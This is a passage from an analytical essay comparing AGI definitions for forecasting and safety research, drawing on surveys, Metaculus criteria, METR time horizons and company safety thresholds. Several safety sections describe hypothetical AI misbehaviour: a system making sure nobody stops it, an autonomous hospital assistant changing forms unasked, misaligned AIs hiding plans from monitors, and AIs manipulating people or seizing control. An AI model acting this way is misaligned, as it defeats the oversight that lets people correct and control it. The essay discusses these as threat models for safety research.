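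In his reply, *AI and the human mind*, the pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that we know how language models generate text, and that this mechanism explains their behaviour without supposing intelligence. To establish AGI, he would want evidence of behaviour that the mechanism cannot fully explain. No computer program could meet this standard, because its mechanism explains everything it does, so the standard cannot help anyone judge a particular machine.

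*Turing cycles* (2026) objects more convincingly that the Nature article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". A model could be generally intelligent by the standard of the first two tiers yet unable to do most people's jobs. Agüera y Arcas sees a slip in the opposite direction. He told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or are really asking whether a machine is conscious.

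Marcus is an interesting case because he has put his criteria in writing. In Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, he and Miles Brundage set out the terms of their bet on 30 December 2024. If AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity; if not, Brundage gives $20,000. The tasks are:

1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions.
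2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond its literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts.
4. Master the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
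8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Using a separate system for each of the ten tasks would not count, but some tailoring to each task is allowed. Judges may accept a demonstration that costs up to about $1 million in computing. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result is good evidence for the fourth task, though most video games are far less tidy than ARC's. Three of the ten tasks require prize-level work, so an AI that did only the other seven would still fall short. A reader complained at the time that those three came close to requiring superintelligence.

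Forrester makes the same complaint and adds that Marcus moved the goalposts by helping to write *A Definition of AGI* and then shifting the debate to the ten tasks. The dates do not support this, because the bet came ten months before the paper and Marcus took the tasks for the bet from essays written in 2023 and 2024. Marcus has indeed endorsed two standards of very different difficulty. But they are compatible, because he and Brundage agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, not that fewer would show its absence.

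Forrester's own standard has also become easier to meet. In 2025 the firm defined AGI as software that can autonomously pursue goals "across domains". It now says AGI has arrived because Astra has reached the first of Forrester's four stages, in which a system works within a specific domain under close supervision. Forrester deserves credit for publishing those criteria in advance, but a system could meet them without being either autonomous or general. Huang likewise stopped mentioning his standard of a billion-dollar company when a new model came out.

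Whether a sceptic has moved the goalposts depends on the definition he started with. Someone who would once have accepted fluent conversation on any topic as proof of AGI, and now asks for a Nobel Prize, has moved them a long way. Someone who has always held Gubrud's definition of 1997, Nilsson's employment test of 2005 or OpenAI's charter definition of 2018 has not moved them, because nobody has shown that any system meets those definitions. ARC Prize did not change its position either when it declined to call Astra AGI, since it had warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

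The Huxiu article that applies several definitions to Astra goes further, arguing that the dispute is itself evidence that AGI has not arrived, because its arrival would have ended the dispute. That would follow if everyone meant the same thing by AGI. But if one person wants a system that can solve new problems and another wants one that can hold down most jobs, they will disagree about any machine that can do the first but not the second.

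## Which definition serves forecasting

The *State of AI Report 2026*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October 2026, ends its list of predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that the report never defines AGI, so nobody will know how to score the prediction. The omission is surprising because Benaich scores his own predictions every year. He counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang had already announced before the report came out that AGI was here. Readers who agree with them will think the prediction is a year late, while readers who prefer the definition in OpenAI's charter may judge it false in 2027 based on the same models.

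A good forecasting target is easy to judge, hard to misread and important, but these requirements conflict. "An AI scores 90 percent on a particular exam" is easy to judge and hard to misread, but reaching that score may have no wider effect. "AI changes the world as much as farming did" would matter enormously, but historians could disagree for decades about when it happened.

### How much the wording matters

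The clearest evidence that wording changes forecasts is a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the results. Some respondents gave dates for HLMI in its strong form, which covers every task, and others for the full automation of labor, when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers put an even chance on HLMI by 2047 and on full automation of labor by 2116.

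An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, yet the forecasts put it 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND, says that full automation also requires economic deployment. That does not explain the gap, because Grace and colleagues told both groups to consider whether automation was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. The order of the questions may have contributed, since the group asked about full automation first gave dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them how hard some jobs are to automate. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause.

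These dates are now mainly of historical interest, and they were unstable even then. A similar survey a year earlier gave 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for full automation. According to the RAND review, framing the same definition differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

A newer survey defines its target much more carefully. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting other events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

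- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The event happens when more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance before 2100 and, if it did happen, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The 2050 date is easy to misread because it is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Someone who gave all the experts' median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 percent, and would not reach 50 percent until the late 2050s.

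In most respects this target is easier than HLMI. It excludes physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and lets the machine cost more than a person. The experts nevertheless gave a later date than the 2023 respondents had given for HLMI, even after a period of rapid progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that most groups had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Unlike the 2023 survey, the 2026 panel also includes economists and policy researchers. The choice of respondents can evidently affect a forecast as much as the definition does.

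Careful wording can also create misunderstandings. In an earlier round, the institute asked what percentage of its panel would, in 2030, choose each of three descriptions of AI progress. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* noted that the answers might not be probabilities. A respondent who was certain that 30 percent of the panel would choose "rapid progress" would answer 30, even if she saw no chance of that description getting the most votes.

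### Two lists on Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus hosts the best-known attempts to turn AGI into a forecasting question. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set four tests, which Metaculus (2023) describes as easy for a typical college-educated person. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set four harder tests, which at least some people can pass. Both questions require a single system that can pass all four tests and is integrated enough to explain what it is doing.

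| Test | Status on public evidence |
|---|---|
| **Weakly general AI** | |
| Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Close, but the contest no longer runs |
| Score 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Met |
| Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from pictures of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data | Score met, training condition unverifiable |
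| Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | No accepted demonstration by a general system |
| **General AI** | |
| Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose the machine | No accepted demonstration |
| Assemble a detailed model car from instructions, using robotic hands | No accepted demonstration |
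| Average 90% on a quiz covering 57 subjects (MMLU), with at least 75% in each | Average met, every subject doubtful |
| Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems (APPS) at the first attempt | Very probably within reach |

For several of these tests, judging whether a system has passed is now harder than passing. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that people who chatted for five minutes with both GPT-4.5 and a person took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. This is strong evidence about short conversations, but someone would have to decide whether it meets the standard of a contest that no longer exists. The limit on SAT papers was meant to prevent memorization, but companies now train models on so much of the internet that outsiders cannot check whether a model stayed within that limit.

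The problem with the quiz is that some of its questions are faulty. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) found errors in 57 percent of the virology questions it analysed. A system could know virology perfectly and still score below 75 percent, because some of the official answers are wrong.

The forecasts have not moved steadily towards the present. The medians below are from Metaculus, except the one for March 2026, which Longterm Wiki recorded.

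| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-2025 | February 2027 | April 2030 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| First half of 2026 | June 2028 | September 2032 (in March) |
| Summer 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The forecast date for general AI has moved much closer over the longer term. In 2020 the median forecast was about 2070, according to the RAND review. But between mid-2025 and early 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later, even though models were improving faster than most forecasters had expected. This is possibly because the question is when a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". A model that could pass all four tests does not count until somebody runs them, and AI companies have little reason to stage a contest from the 2010s.

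Another summer forecast, in which Metaculus users expected superintelligence 28 months after weakly general AI, fits badly with these two. Counting from September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before their median date for general AI. Medians from different groups of forecasters cannot strictly be added, but the result suggests that some forecasters do not regard the harder list as a step towards superintelligence. The model car task is a likely reason, since a machine could surpass every scientist before anyone had it build a model car.

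Meeting the easier list would not satisfy any of the main definitions of AGI. It doesn't test long-term memory, which the ten-ability list requires, or paid work, which the charter requires, and only the video game requires the system to learn much. The harder list comes closer, because a judge with two hours could teach the system an unfamiliar subject and test what it had learned, which is a fair test of whether it meets Byrnes's short account. However, a system that forgot everything after two hours could still pass. The harder list also requires control of a robot, so a system that founded companies and new sciences would fail if nobody had connected it to one.

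The Manifold prediction market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will resolve according to whether its creator feels comfortable applying the term AGI to the system that meets Metaculus' criteria. It stood at 76 percent for "too weak". The creator worries that "a rigid model" that cannot create new capabilities for itself might still qualify. The market has too few traders for the figure to mean much, but its design is interesting because it uses an intuition about AGI to check a list of abilities.

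Forecasters nevertheless expect the world to be very different once AGI arrives. Small groups on Metaculus predict that, five years afterwards, only about 40 percent of the US population will be employed, compared with about 60 percent in recent years, and that world GDP will be growing by 7.4 percent a year. The ability to assemble a model car, which is one of the tests, would not cause these changes. The predictions make sense only if a system that passes the tests can also do a great deal that the tests do not measure.

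### Measuring AI in hours of human work

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes replacing the single threshold with a scale. A system is a *t*-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time *t* to do the task. A one-minute AGI would have to answer questions about a short passage of text, and a one-hour AGI would have to write short articles and sit exams. A one-month AGI would have to do things like found a company, as in Byrnes's example. Ngo extends the scale to groups of people, so that something like a superintelligence would outperform eight billion people working together for a year.

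Ngo's scale gives a forecaster a series of dates instead of one, and it counts a system that can do hour-long tasks but not week-long ones as partial progress. But nobody has drawn up a representative sample of "most cognitive tasks", so it is as hard to apply as the OpenAI charter's "most economically valuable work".

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a narrower version. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. The model usually does worse on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model would succeed half the time, called the model's *time horizon*. METR's original paper, whose authors include Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), estimated the best models' time horizon at about 50 minutes and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

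*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached a horizon of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) in September 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) in the autumn of 2028.

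These dates are less exact than they look. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At 3.6 months per doubling, that elevenfold range equals about a year of progress. The horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace. METR warns against reading it as how long the model can work by itself, since models usually finish much faster than people.

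The choice of tasks also matters. METR's latest tests included work that needs judgement, such as designing new evaluations for AI, and its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data on how AI performs in real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, horizons estimated from the trend are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A model with a 27-hour time horizon is therefore far from being a 27-hour AGI in Ngo's sense.

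The scale also doesn't specify which horizon would matter. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, used METR's trend to forecast when AI would take over programming at AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon needed for this from three years to one because a new model had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). At the current pace, that change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier. In August the group wrote that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough, and began using other methods (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

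### Forecasting consequences

The definition of transformative AI requires an enormous effect, so anything that meets it is important, but it leaves the date unclear. Suppose that a model released in 2028 would transform the economy over 20 years if all AI research then stopped, and that a 2031 model would do it in three years. People would probably credit the later model, although the earlier one was already sufficient. Forecasters therefore have to say whether they are predicting when a sufficient system will exist or when the transformation will begin.

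The RAND review separates three dates: when a capability first exists, when people have built it into widely used products, and when it measurably affects society. The gaps can be long (two to four decades for electricity in American factories), though software can spread much faster. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. In exercises the review describes, participants' policy recommendations varied widely depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

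Forecasters can also predict the consequences of AI without defining AGI. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public how AI would affect the US economy. Governments publish many economic statistics, so forecasts of them are easy to score. But the statistics cannot isolate AI's contribution, and they are of little use to someone who needs a warning before the effects appear.

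Automated AI research is a more specific target. If AI can do the work of AI researchers, it may speed up its own development, and many other milestones would then come sooner. The AI Futures Project's milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher", reached roughly when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI and keep a team of the world's best. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that this would probably happen in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development much. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress, had given it only an even chance of happening before 2029.

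The change was mainly due to METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Outsiders can hardly check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations.

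The milestone is therefore important but hard to judge. Like Byrnes's, it is a thought experiment, since no company is likely to face a choice between all its researchers and all its AI. Someone betting on the milestone would need a substitute that is easier to observe. The RAND review suggests watching for systems that can complete software projects lasting several weeks by themselves, and for when AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Outsiders could test for the first, but they would have to rely on what companies disclose to judge the second.

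### Choosing the event and the evidence

Lists have a large practical advantage because they let forecasters find out when they are wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. Anyone who had expected slow progress could revise their views within weeks. A forecast of when AI will meet Byrnes's criterion, "can work out what it was never taught", can't be corrected this way, because a forecaster can always decide that the latest model has not quite done it.

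Forecasters can also learn from small, varied predictions. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) lists two tasks in each of five areas, including video games, logistics and mathematics. It gives AI about an 80 percent chance of managing the easier task in each area by the end of the year, and about a 20 percent chance of managing the harder one. One of the easier tasks is to play a game as difficult as Pokémon at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, without special training. If AI manages all the harder tasks too, it has progressed faster than predicted. Using ten tasks keeps any single odd test from distorting the result much.

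The disadvantage of lists is that someone who forecasts them well may still be wrong about the event people care about. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still differ greatly about when HLMI will arrive, because one of them thinks benchmarks are weak evidence about it. Lists also reflect what seemed difficult when they were written. Pronoun puzzles seemed a reasonable sign of general intelligence in 2020, but few people would now change their plans because a machine had solved them. The RAND review argues that resolvable targets probably make forecasts too early, because they are narrower and so easier to reach. That is plausible for the weakly general list, but the model car requirement could delay completion of the harder list until long after the important event.

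A short account cannot settle the bet, but it helps a forecaster notice both kinds of mistake. Byrnes's definition would give a clear reason not to count a model as AGI if it passed Barnett's four tests but could not learn a new job. It would also explain why a system that had founded a new science should count, even if it had no robotic hands.

Forecasters can use both kinds of definition if they state how they think the two are connected. For example, a forecaster might predict that AI will be able to do month-long software projects by the end of 2027, and that if it can, a superhuman AI researcher has a 60 percent chance of following within a year. The first prediction is easy to score. If it comes true and the researcher does not follow, the forecaster learns something about the connection that they could not have learned by forecasting either event alone.

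The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is the best of those considered here for a single forecast of AGI. It concerns work, which matters to most people, and it specifies the occupations, the human standard and the cost. Because it compares machines with the professionals of 2025, it also avoids Togelius's objection that valuable work keeps changing. Its weakness is that it relies on a panel to judge. Nobody has tested AI on most tasks in most occupations, so the panel would have to rely partly on impressions, and its members are really predicting what their colleagues will say.

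Much of the disagreement between forecasts would remain even if forecasters shared a better definition. The AI Futures Project gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. The institute's standard is lower, the 90th percentile on 90 percent of tasks, yet its experts expect AI to meet it around 2050. The forecasts differ because the two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve.

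## Which definition serves safety research

Safety researchers have to prepare for harm in advance, whereas forecasters can wait to see whether their predictions come true. A safeguard to stop AI from helping people make a virus is of little use once the virus is spreading. A definition for safety research should therefore include systems that could do great harm, even if it is less exact than a forecaster would like.

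The abilities a definition should cover depend on the kind of danger being studied. In misuse, a person uses an AI to do harm, and the AI may need only a single expert skill. In misalignment, the AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, and the harm it can do depends much more on whether it can plan, act and learn without help.

### Why combinations of abilities matter

Seth Herd, who has spent more than two decades studying how the brain carries out complex thought, is mainly concerned with misalignment. The name of his definition, *Real AGI*, is an acronym for reasoning, reflective entities with autonomy and learning. Each capacity makes a system more useful, which gives companies a reason to add it:

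- **Reasoning** lets a system get better answers by thinking for longer.
- **Reflection** is thinking about its own thinking. It helps a system organize its work, and it also affects whether the system's goals stay the same.
- **Autonomy** lets a system act without close direction and set itself new subgoals. Herd points out that one useful subgoal is to make sure nobody stops it from working on the main one.
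- **Learning** here means continuing to learn from experience after training.

In *Sapience, understanding, and “AGI”* (2023), Herd had already argued that AI with capacities like these needs a different risk model from AI without them. In a hypothetical case, a hospital tests an assistant whose goal is to shorten the waiting list and finds that it behaves well. If the assistant's knowledge stays fixed and it acts only on request, the tests are good evidence of how it will behave next month. If it keeps learning, it may discover that longer forms discourage patients from registering. Its goal has not changed, but the tests did not cover what it has learned. If it is also autonomous, it can lengthen the forms without asking anyone.

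Herd calls it wishful thinking that developers could avoid the problem by leaving out one of the capacities, because he expects each one to be easy to add compared with building the language model. A commenter objected that connecting the parts of an AI system is harder than Herd implied. Herd agreed that two such projects he had worked on were a nightmare, but replied that a language model makes the job easier because it is intelligent enough to control the other parts. Leading models now reason at length and carry out long tasks without direction, which supports Herd's 2024 argument, but lasting learning has been slower to arrive, and GPT-6 Astra still lacked it.

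The physicist Anthony Aguirre also defines AGI as a combination of properties: high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. AlphaFold is highly intelligent in its own field but neither general nor autonomous, and a chatbot that waits for instructions can be intelligent and general without being autonomous. The definition therefore suggests what developers might build instead of AGI. One example is "tool AI", which supports human decisions and stays under guaranteed control, according to the glossary in *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of Aguirre's book-length essay *Keep the Future Human*.

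However, Aguirre's definition of "full" AGI would give a late warning of danger. It requires AI to match or beat top experts at essentially every mental task, which no human can do. He asks readers to imagine the ten most capable people they know combined into one tireless worker who speaks 100 languages. In one of his examples, a crime syndicate's AI hacks, impersonates and blackmails thousands of victims at once. An AI could do this without being any good at medicine or management. Aguirre also names lower grades, such as "expert-competitive" AI with limited autonomy, and much of the danger he describes could begin there.

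In the discussion *Is there actually a reason to use the term AGI/ASI anymore?* (2025), Herd acknowledges that his attempts at a better definition became tied to theories about how AI will develop. He defines AGI by the set of capacities he expects to be the turning point, and people with other theories would choose other capacities. This makes his definition a poor neutral standard, but a safety researcher might still want it because it contains a theory of the danger and so directs attention to particular capacities. If the theory is wrong, critics can explain which capacity it overlooked.

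Byrnes describes a general intelligence as one that can work out what it was never taught, which gives safety researchers another reason to care about generality itself. Testers can check that a model does not know how to make a nerve agent, but that result may be out of date within weeks if the model can learn difficult new things by itself.

### What a list can and cannot warn of

A capability list shows which abilities a system lacks, so researchers can watch for them to appear. GPT-5, for example, scored zero on long-term memory storage. A misaligned system that could not remember anything between sessions would have to write down any long-term plan, and people might find the notes. If memory scores rose, the people monitoring such systems would know that they could no longer count on a plan being written down.

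The AGI Score helps much less with other dangers. It has no item for acting without direction or for deceiving people, and planning is worth one point out of 100. Biology appears only as part of general knowledge. This is because the list is meant to cover what well-educated adults can do, and very few of them can design a virus or break into a power grid.

*A Definition of AGI* concedes that some strategically important kinds of AI "can arrive before or after AGI", and defines six of them:

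| Type | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Design and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out complex, multi-stage attacks on critical infrastructure such as energy grids |
| Self-sustaining AI | Run indefinitely by itself, acquire resources and defend its existence |
| Recursive AI | Do all the research and development needed to create much more advanced AI, without human input |
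| Superintelligence | Greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains |
| Replacement AI | Do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones, so that human labour loses its economic value |

Pandemic AI and cyberwarfare AI need expertise in only one field, so they could easily be built before a system that matches an educated adult at everything. Recursive AI could be too, since designing a better model does not require some human abilities, such as recognizing rhythm. Hendrycks and colleagues think recursive AI might lead to superintelligence. Replacement AI will probably come after AGI, because their definition of AGI does not require physical work.

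These types are closer to what a safety researcher needs than the score is, but their wording can exclude relevant systems. The definition of Pandemic AI requires a system to produce a pathogen as well as design it. An AI that designed one and talked a laboratory technician through every step of making it would not strictly qualify, although the outcome could be the same.

### Toner's cloud

If the important dangers can come before or after AGI, safety researchers may not need the term. Toner compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single object from a distance but has no clear edge up close. In the early 2000s, when AI systems read postcodes or filtered spam, all the definitions of AGI lay in roughly the same direction, and the word was useful for pointing that way. Today's systems are inside the cloud, since they meet some people's definitions but fall well short of others'. One person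 may now use "AGI" for a 2025 chatbot with tools, another for AI that could run civilization without people, and a third for a machine that works exactly like a brain, consciousness included.

Toner wrote this several months before GPT-6 Astra, and the arguments over that model fit her description well. She thinks the term "AGI" had stopped being useful by 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but not at human level in most ways.

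She separates two things people use the word for. Some want to predict a sudden change: life goes on much as before until AGI arrives, and then everything is different. Toner advises them to name the milestone that would cause the change and explain why. She offers four:

- fully automated AI research, which could make AI improve very rapidly
- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause massive and permanent job losses
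- self-sufficient AI, which would not need humans and could dispense with them
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, which should change how people treat it

Other people say "AGI" to make the point that AI still has a long way to go. Toner suggests that they say so directly or use "superintelligence", which is also vague but is far enough from existing systems to indicate a direction.

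The word "AGI" can hide the differences between Toner's four milestones. They call for different experts and different preparations, and an AI could reach any of them without the others. For instance, a company could automate its research with systems that nobody has reason to think are conscious. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop about one of the milestones, automated AI research, where participants did not have to settle what AGI is.

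Toner's advice about superintelligence may not last. One of her readers already sees misleading definitions of the term appearing, and if AI keeps improving, the term will eventually become as unclear as AGI. Togelius (2025) goes further in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, arguing that nobody can define AGI. That seems too strong, since several current definitions are clear enough to apply.

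### AI that could survive without people

Ajeya Cotra developed the idea of self-sufficient AI in early 2026 in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits. She asks what would happen if every human being suddenly dropped dead. A self-sufficient AI population could keep making copies of itself indefinitely. The definition includes the chips, power stations and robots as well as the software, and she goes through what such a population would have to do:

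1. **Stay switched on.** Machines wear out, so the AIs would need robots to repair and replace the power supply, the chips and the buildings that house them.
2. **Make more copies.** At first they could fit more copies onto the same chips by making their software more efficient. After that they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations.
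3. **Deal with shortages and disasters.** They would have to replace materials and energy sources that ran out, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare threats such as geomagnetic storms.
4. **Discover new science.** Continued growth would eventually require technology far beyond anything people have invented.

Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. On her view, if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the machines could probably carry on for centuries. She expects many people who say AGI is already here to find this absurd, and she considers that an advantage because it exposes a real disagreement about the future.

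An AI might have the skills to do all this work but not yet be set up to do it. If people still maintained the power stations by hand, the AIs could run out of electricity before they had built enough robots. Cotra accepts that her milestone depends on how widely companies use AI as well as on what AI can do. She expects the gap between ability and use to last no more than a couple of years, because chip makers and AI companies will be in a hurry to automate their own work. She also expects a confusing period in which people still do a few jobs and nobody knows whether the machines could manage without them.

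Self-sufficiency matters for safety because AIs could not kill everyone and survive without it. The milestone is still a poor signal to start preparing. Cotra warns against waiting for it, since AIs might take control of the world while depending on people for physical work, or might manipulate or force people into building what they lacked. The concept is more useful for examining existing models, because a misaligned model that tried to seize power this year would try to become less dependent on people, and researchers can look for signs of that.

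### AI that could take over

Some safety researchers use the term "takeover-capable AI" for AI that could seize control from humanity if it tried. One proposed definition sets the threshold at the point where governments and other institutions could no longer prevent a takeover by intervening over the next few months. This point matters because raising the alarm could still help before then.

Judging when a system reaches that threshold is very hard. People disagree about which interventions are plausible, whether delaying a takeover counts as preventing it, and whether to include a small group of people who seize power with an AI's help. Cotra considered a similar milestone but preferred self-sufficiency, partly because it is unclear what counts as a takeover. Researchers also cannot run the full test safely. They can only test component skills, such as hacking or persuasion, and then argue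 about whether those skills together meet the threshold. Even a correct verdict would not show whether the system wanted to take over.

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on misalignment, proposes a scale that should be easier to measure. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (2024), a "3x AI" is one that helps an AI company as much as making all its employees work three times as fast. Progress as a whole would speed up by less. Greenblatt assumes that two-fifths of progress comes from better software, and guesses that limited computing power would cancel a quarter of the gain:

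2/5 × (1 + 2 × 0.75) + 3/5 = 1.6

A 3x AI would therefore make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. The scale continues to 10x AIs, and then to AI that beats top experts at virtually every task they could do remotely. Some people call this last level AGI, but Greenblatt gives it a separate name for clarity. Researchers can use a scale like this to ask whether a particular safeguard would still work at 3x and at 10x. However, a commenter points out that the scale could miss an AI that speeds up researchers' usual work very little but still causes explosive progress by doing something they never do, such as mass-producing material for training other AIs.

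### One forgetful expert

A hypothetical system shows how these definitions differ. It can design viruses and break into computer networks better than almost any specialist. Once a person starts it, it can work on a problem for several hours, but it keeps no memory between sessions.

| Definition | Does the system meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Works out what it was never taught (Byrnes) | Unclear | It may solve new problems, but it keeps nothing |
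| Real AGI (Herd) | No | It does not go on learning |
| Full AGI (Aguirre) | No | It is an expert in only two fields |
| Full marks on ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No | It scores zero for memory storage |
| Pandemic AI | Only with a laboratory | It has to produce the virus too |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Probably | A serious attack might fit into one session |
| Self-sufficient AI (Cotra) | No | It cannot run mines or power stations |
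| Takeover-capable AI | Probably not by itself | It cannot follow a plan for long |
| 3x AI (Greenblatt) | Unknown | Its two skills say little about AI research |

All the definitions of AGI except perhaps Byrnes's exclude a system that can't remember earlier sessions but could help someone kill millions of people. The lack of memory would be a serious drawback for an employer but much less of a problem for a terrorist, who could remember the earlier sessions himself and paste his notes into the next one.

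Herd could fairly reply that he was defining a system that might turn against people of its own accord. Amnesia would hold such a system back, but how much depends on the harness. If someone adds a file of notes that the system reads at the start of each session, much of the obstacle disappears without any change to the model. A missing ability therefore protects people only temporarily, and anyone relying on that protection needs to know how easily someone could supply the ability.

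The opposite case is a system that matches a well-educated adult on all ten abilities, including memory, but is not an expert in anything. It would have a strong claim to be AGI, yet it could not design a virus. A single copy working as a receptionist might be no more dangerous than a human receptionist, but a million copies writing the code that trains the next generation of AI could be much more dangerous. The ten abilities do not distinguish these situations, which differ in how people use the system and what they give it access to.

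### Thresholds in company safety policies

AI companies' own safety policies mostly manage without a definition of AGI. They use capability thresholds, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes as levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require strong new protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out four:

- **Known types of chemical and biological weapons.** The AI could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
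- **New chemical and biological weapons.** A well-funded team could use the AI in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise have to recruit.
- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** People rely heavily on the AI and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. It could then plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely.
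- **Automated research.** The AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

The forgetful expert would probably meet both weapons thresholds, since neither requires it to remember anything. The well-rounded but ordinary system could meet the misalignment threshold if a company gave it enough access. So these thresholds cover two dangerous cases that the definitions of AGI handle badly. The research threshold may already be close, since METR's uncertain estimate of Anthropic's recent pace is near the doubling the policy describes.

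OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability levels. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published two days before it released GPT-6 Astra, rates Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first time a model has received that rating. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It needed safeguards whether or not it was AGI.

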